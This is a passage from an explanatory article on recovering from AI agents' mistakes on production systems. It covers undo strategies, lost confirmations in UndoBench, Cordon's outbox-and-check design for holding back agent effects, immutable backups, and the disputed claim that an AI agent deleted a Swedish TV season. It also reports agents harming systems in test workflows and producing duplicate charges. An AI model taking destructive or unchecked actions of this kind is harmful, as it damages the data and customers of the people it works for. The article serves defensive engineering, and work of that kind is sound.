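| Everything that is ready at once | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

CloudWeaver was 22.6% faster than running one operation at a time, but the test used only one small workload. A simple retry would probably have completed the sixth operation in the parallel run, and the researchers don't report how long that would have taken. All six operations created something, so the test also didn't cover the conflict over the virtual machine. CloudWeaver can hold back one of those two agents and report the reason, but a person or a policy still has to determine whether the machine should exist.

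### Restoring, reversing and compensating

"Undo" can mean three different things, and they leave the shop in different positions.

| Kind of undoing | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a state | Return the database to the minute before the migration | Nothing from after that minute, including new orders |
| Running the opposite action | Drop the `delivery_region` column | New orders, without their regions |
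| Compensating | Refund a customer who paid twice | Both the payment and the refund |

On a clone, restoring an earlier state is nearly always the best choice because nobody else's work is there. On production, a restore loses orders for the same reason that swapping in the clone does. If the migration has damaged some values, the shop can instead restore the earlier state to a separate database and copy only those values back.

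Undoing a change with opposite actions keeps the new orders, but some changes can't be fully undone this way. Dropping a column and adding it again gives an empty column. Enlarging the disk can't be undone either, because AWS doesn't let customers shrink the disk of an existing database server. The shop should also test the opposite script on the clone to find these problems before the live run.

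The order of the steps matters too. The shop has to withdraw the new checkout code before it drops the column, or every new order will fail. *DART* (2026), which studies recovery in agents' workflows, concludes that when later work has to survive, saved states aren't enough and the system also needs a rule for which rollbacks it may perform. Stratus, a 2025 system in which several agents repair faults in cloud services, undoes a repair that made matters worse before trying another. Undoing a repair is only as safe as the action that reverses it.

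Compensation is for effects that have left the system. If the agent's rule assigns the wrong region to 300 orders and the warehouse ships them, correcting the column doesn't bring the parcels back. The shop has to pay for a second delivery and write to 300 customers. A refund restores the customer's balance, but the bank statement shows both the charge and the refund, and the customer may have been short of money in between.

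Few studies of agents address any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 include retrieval of stored information, and only 27 offer any kind of rollback. None reports how often recovery from corrupted stored data succeeded or what resources it required.

The 27 include works that only revert an agent's own memory, so fewer than 27 can undo an outside effect such as a payment. The count is also uncertain, because two people who independently labelled a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. Even several times as many would still be a small share. The survey covers agents' stored information, not database products, many of which have offered restores for decades.

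### When the confirmation goes missing

Before undoing or repeating a step, the runner has to determine whether the step took effect. For example, if the connection breaks after the server commits batch 57 but before the reply arrives, the runner receives an error even though the orders have changed.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents recover from faults in 36 workflows, in areas such as databases, payments and cloud services. Each trial runs the agent twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Comparing the two runs separates agents that can't do the task from agents that can't recover.

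The main study tested two small models on 12 of the workflows. In every run with a fault, the change went through but the confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. In trials where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault 46.72% of the time. Simply repeating the call produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.33% of the trials where agents tried it.

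Newer models did no better, since even a more capable model can't determine from a broken connection whether the server committed the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together completed 79.20% of the normal runs, but with simple retries they recovered in only 21.48% of the trials they could otherwise complete.

Sah and colleagues also varied the moment of the fault in four of the workflows, using the two newer models. The table shows how often each method recovered:

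| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Repeat with a unique key | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Check first, then repeat | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

A unique key lets a server that supports it recognise and ignore a repeated request. Only three of the 12 workflows in the main study had this support. When the researchers added it to all 12, recovery with the newer models rose to 97.24% and duplicates disappeared.

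The faults partway through are the most relevant to migrations. Every success in that column came from one cloud workflow, where the agent could see that a new service was already running. In the database workflow, the fault left some tables created but not recorded in the migration's own list, and no method repaired the mismatch. With only twelve workflows, the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

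If `batch` is the primary key of the shop's `fill_progress` table, each batch can be recorded only once. When the runner repeats batch 57 after a lost reply, Postgres rejects the second `57` and rolls back the whole transaction, including the `UPDATE`. The runner can then check that the batch is finished and move on. Repeating a batch of this fill would be harmless, but the same table would stop a script from adding loyalty points twice. Because each batch is a single transaction, a crash also can't leave it half done.

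### Holding back effects until a check

An effect that hasn't happened yet needs no undoing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that delays an agent's effects until it has checked the whole task:

1. The agent's file changes go to a separate copy, which the agent sees as its normal workspace.
2. Emails, network requests and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox.
3. Cordon records which results the agent used for each later step.
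4. At the end, it checks the changes and the outbox together against its rules.
5. If they pass, it applies the file changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

Checking an agent's steps together can catch problems that are not visible in any single step. For example, an agent may read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks normal, but together they could leak the password.

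The researchers tested 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent caused harm in all 45. Methods based on existing defences, such as checks on single commands or outgoing text, stopped 14 in time and noticed another 5 too late. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles risks that no rule covers. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

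In 15 rollback trials, Cordon discarded the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Restoring files with the version-control tool Git took about 11 milliseconds and typically left 73 differences behind, because Git's restore command ignores untracked files. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials.

These times are for files on the agent's own machine. Cordon can't roll back an `UPDATE` that a remote database has already committed, and once it has released an email, it can only record what happened and help with compensation. The outbox is more useful for the shop. If the new regions trigger messages to the courier, the shop can hold them until someone has checked the first 4 million orders. Cordon also blocks any task that would delete more than a set number of files, and the runner could easily do the same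 with rows.

### Delayed deletion and backups

Some mistaken deletions get past every check, so the shop should delay deletions where it can. Replit's support staff can recover a removed production database for seven days, and Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume. The shop can likewise rename a column it no longer needs and drop it a month later. Any forgotten program that still uses the old name will then fail while the data still exists.

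A delay before permanent deletion protects only against the kind of deletion it was built for. Replit has separate procedures for recovering a removed database and recovering deleted rows, and the seven-day period for recovering a removed database doesn't start when an agent empties a table. To guard against emptied tables, a team needs a backup that the agent can't delete.

The backup is kept in a separate account where production can add files but not change or delete them, and the storage service blocks deletions for a fixed period, such as 30 days. This prevents a stray `terraform destroy` or a stolen production password from removing the backup. At DataTalks.Club, the automated snapshots disappeared along with the database.

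With only a nightly copy, the shop could still lose up to 24,000 orders, a full day's worth. If production also continuously sends its write-ahead log to the backup account, the shop can restore the database to almost any moment and loses at most the last few minutes of orders.

The fill itself makes such a restore slower because it produces about 1.2 TB of log. If the latest full copy was made before the fill, the restored server has to replay all of that log, which takes nearly 17 hours at 20 MB a second. Copying the 1 TB database back at 100 MB a second takes less than three hours. The shop should therefore make a new full copy as soon as the fill finishes.

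Nobody knows whether a backup works until someone has restored it. A program can practise this every week in a test account:

1. It restores the newest backup, using credentials that don't work on production.
2. It checks the time of the newest order and compares the number of orders with production's.
3. It starts the checkout program on the restored database and places a test order.
4. It records how long the restore took and how much recent data was missing.

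The program should report its successes as well as its failures. If it only reports failures, the shop won't notice when the program stops running.

### The lost season of The Challenge Sverige

In October 2026, the Swedish production company Mastiff had finished editing a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* for the broadcaster TV4 when someone or something deleted the edited episodes from the server and the backup failed. The premiere was about a month away.

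The newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Mastiff had let an AI agent into the server and that the agent had deleted everything. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it didn't know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, "TV4 postpones premiere").

TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed human error and said that no AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that this didn't rule out some AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that a TV4 investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. This account is the better supported so far, but it comes from the broadcaster itself, and the news reports give no technical details that would let outsiders check it.

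The accounts agree more closely on the damage. Lindqvist said the main problem was that the backup hadn't worked. *Aftonbladet*'s sources put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The raw footage survived, but the production team has to edit the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

A working backup would have limited the damage no matter who deleted the files, and a practice restore would probably have shown that the backup was faulty while the episodes still existed. The surviving footage made it possible to repeat the work. Similarly, the shop can rebuild its new column by working out each region again from the postcodes. It can't recreate the orders from other data, so they should come first when it decides what to back up and how often to practise restoring it.
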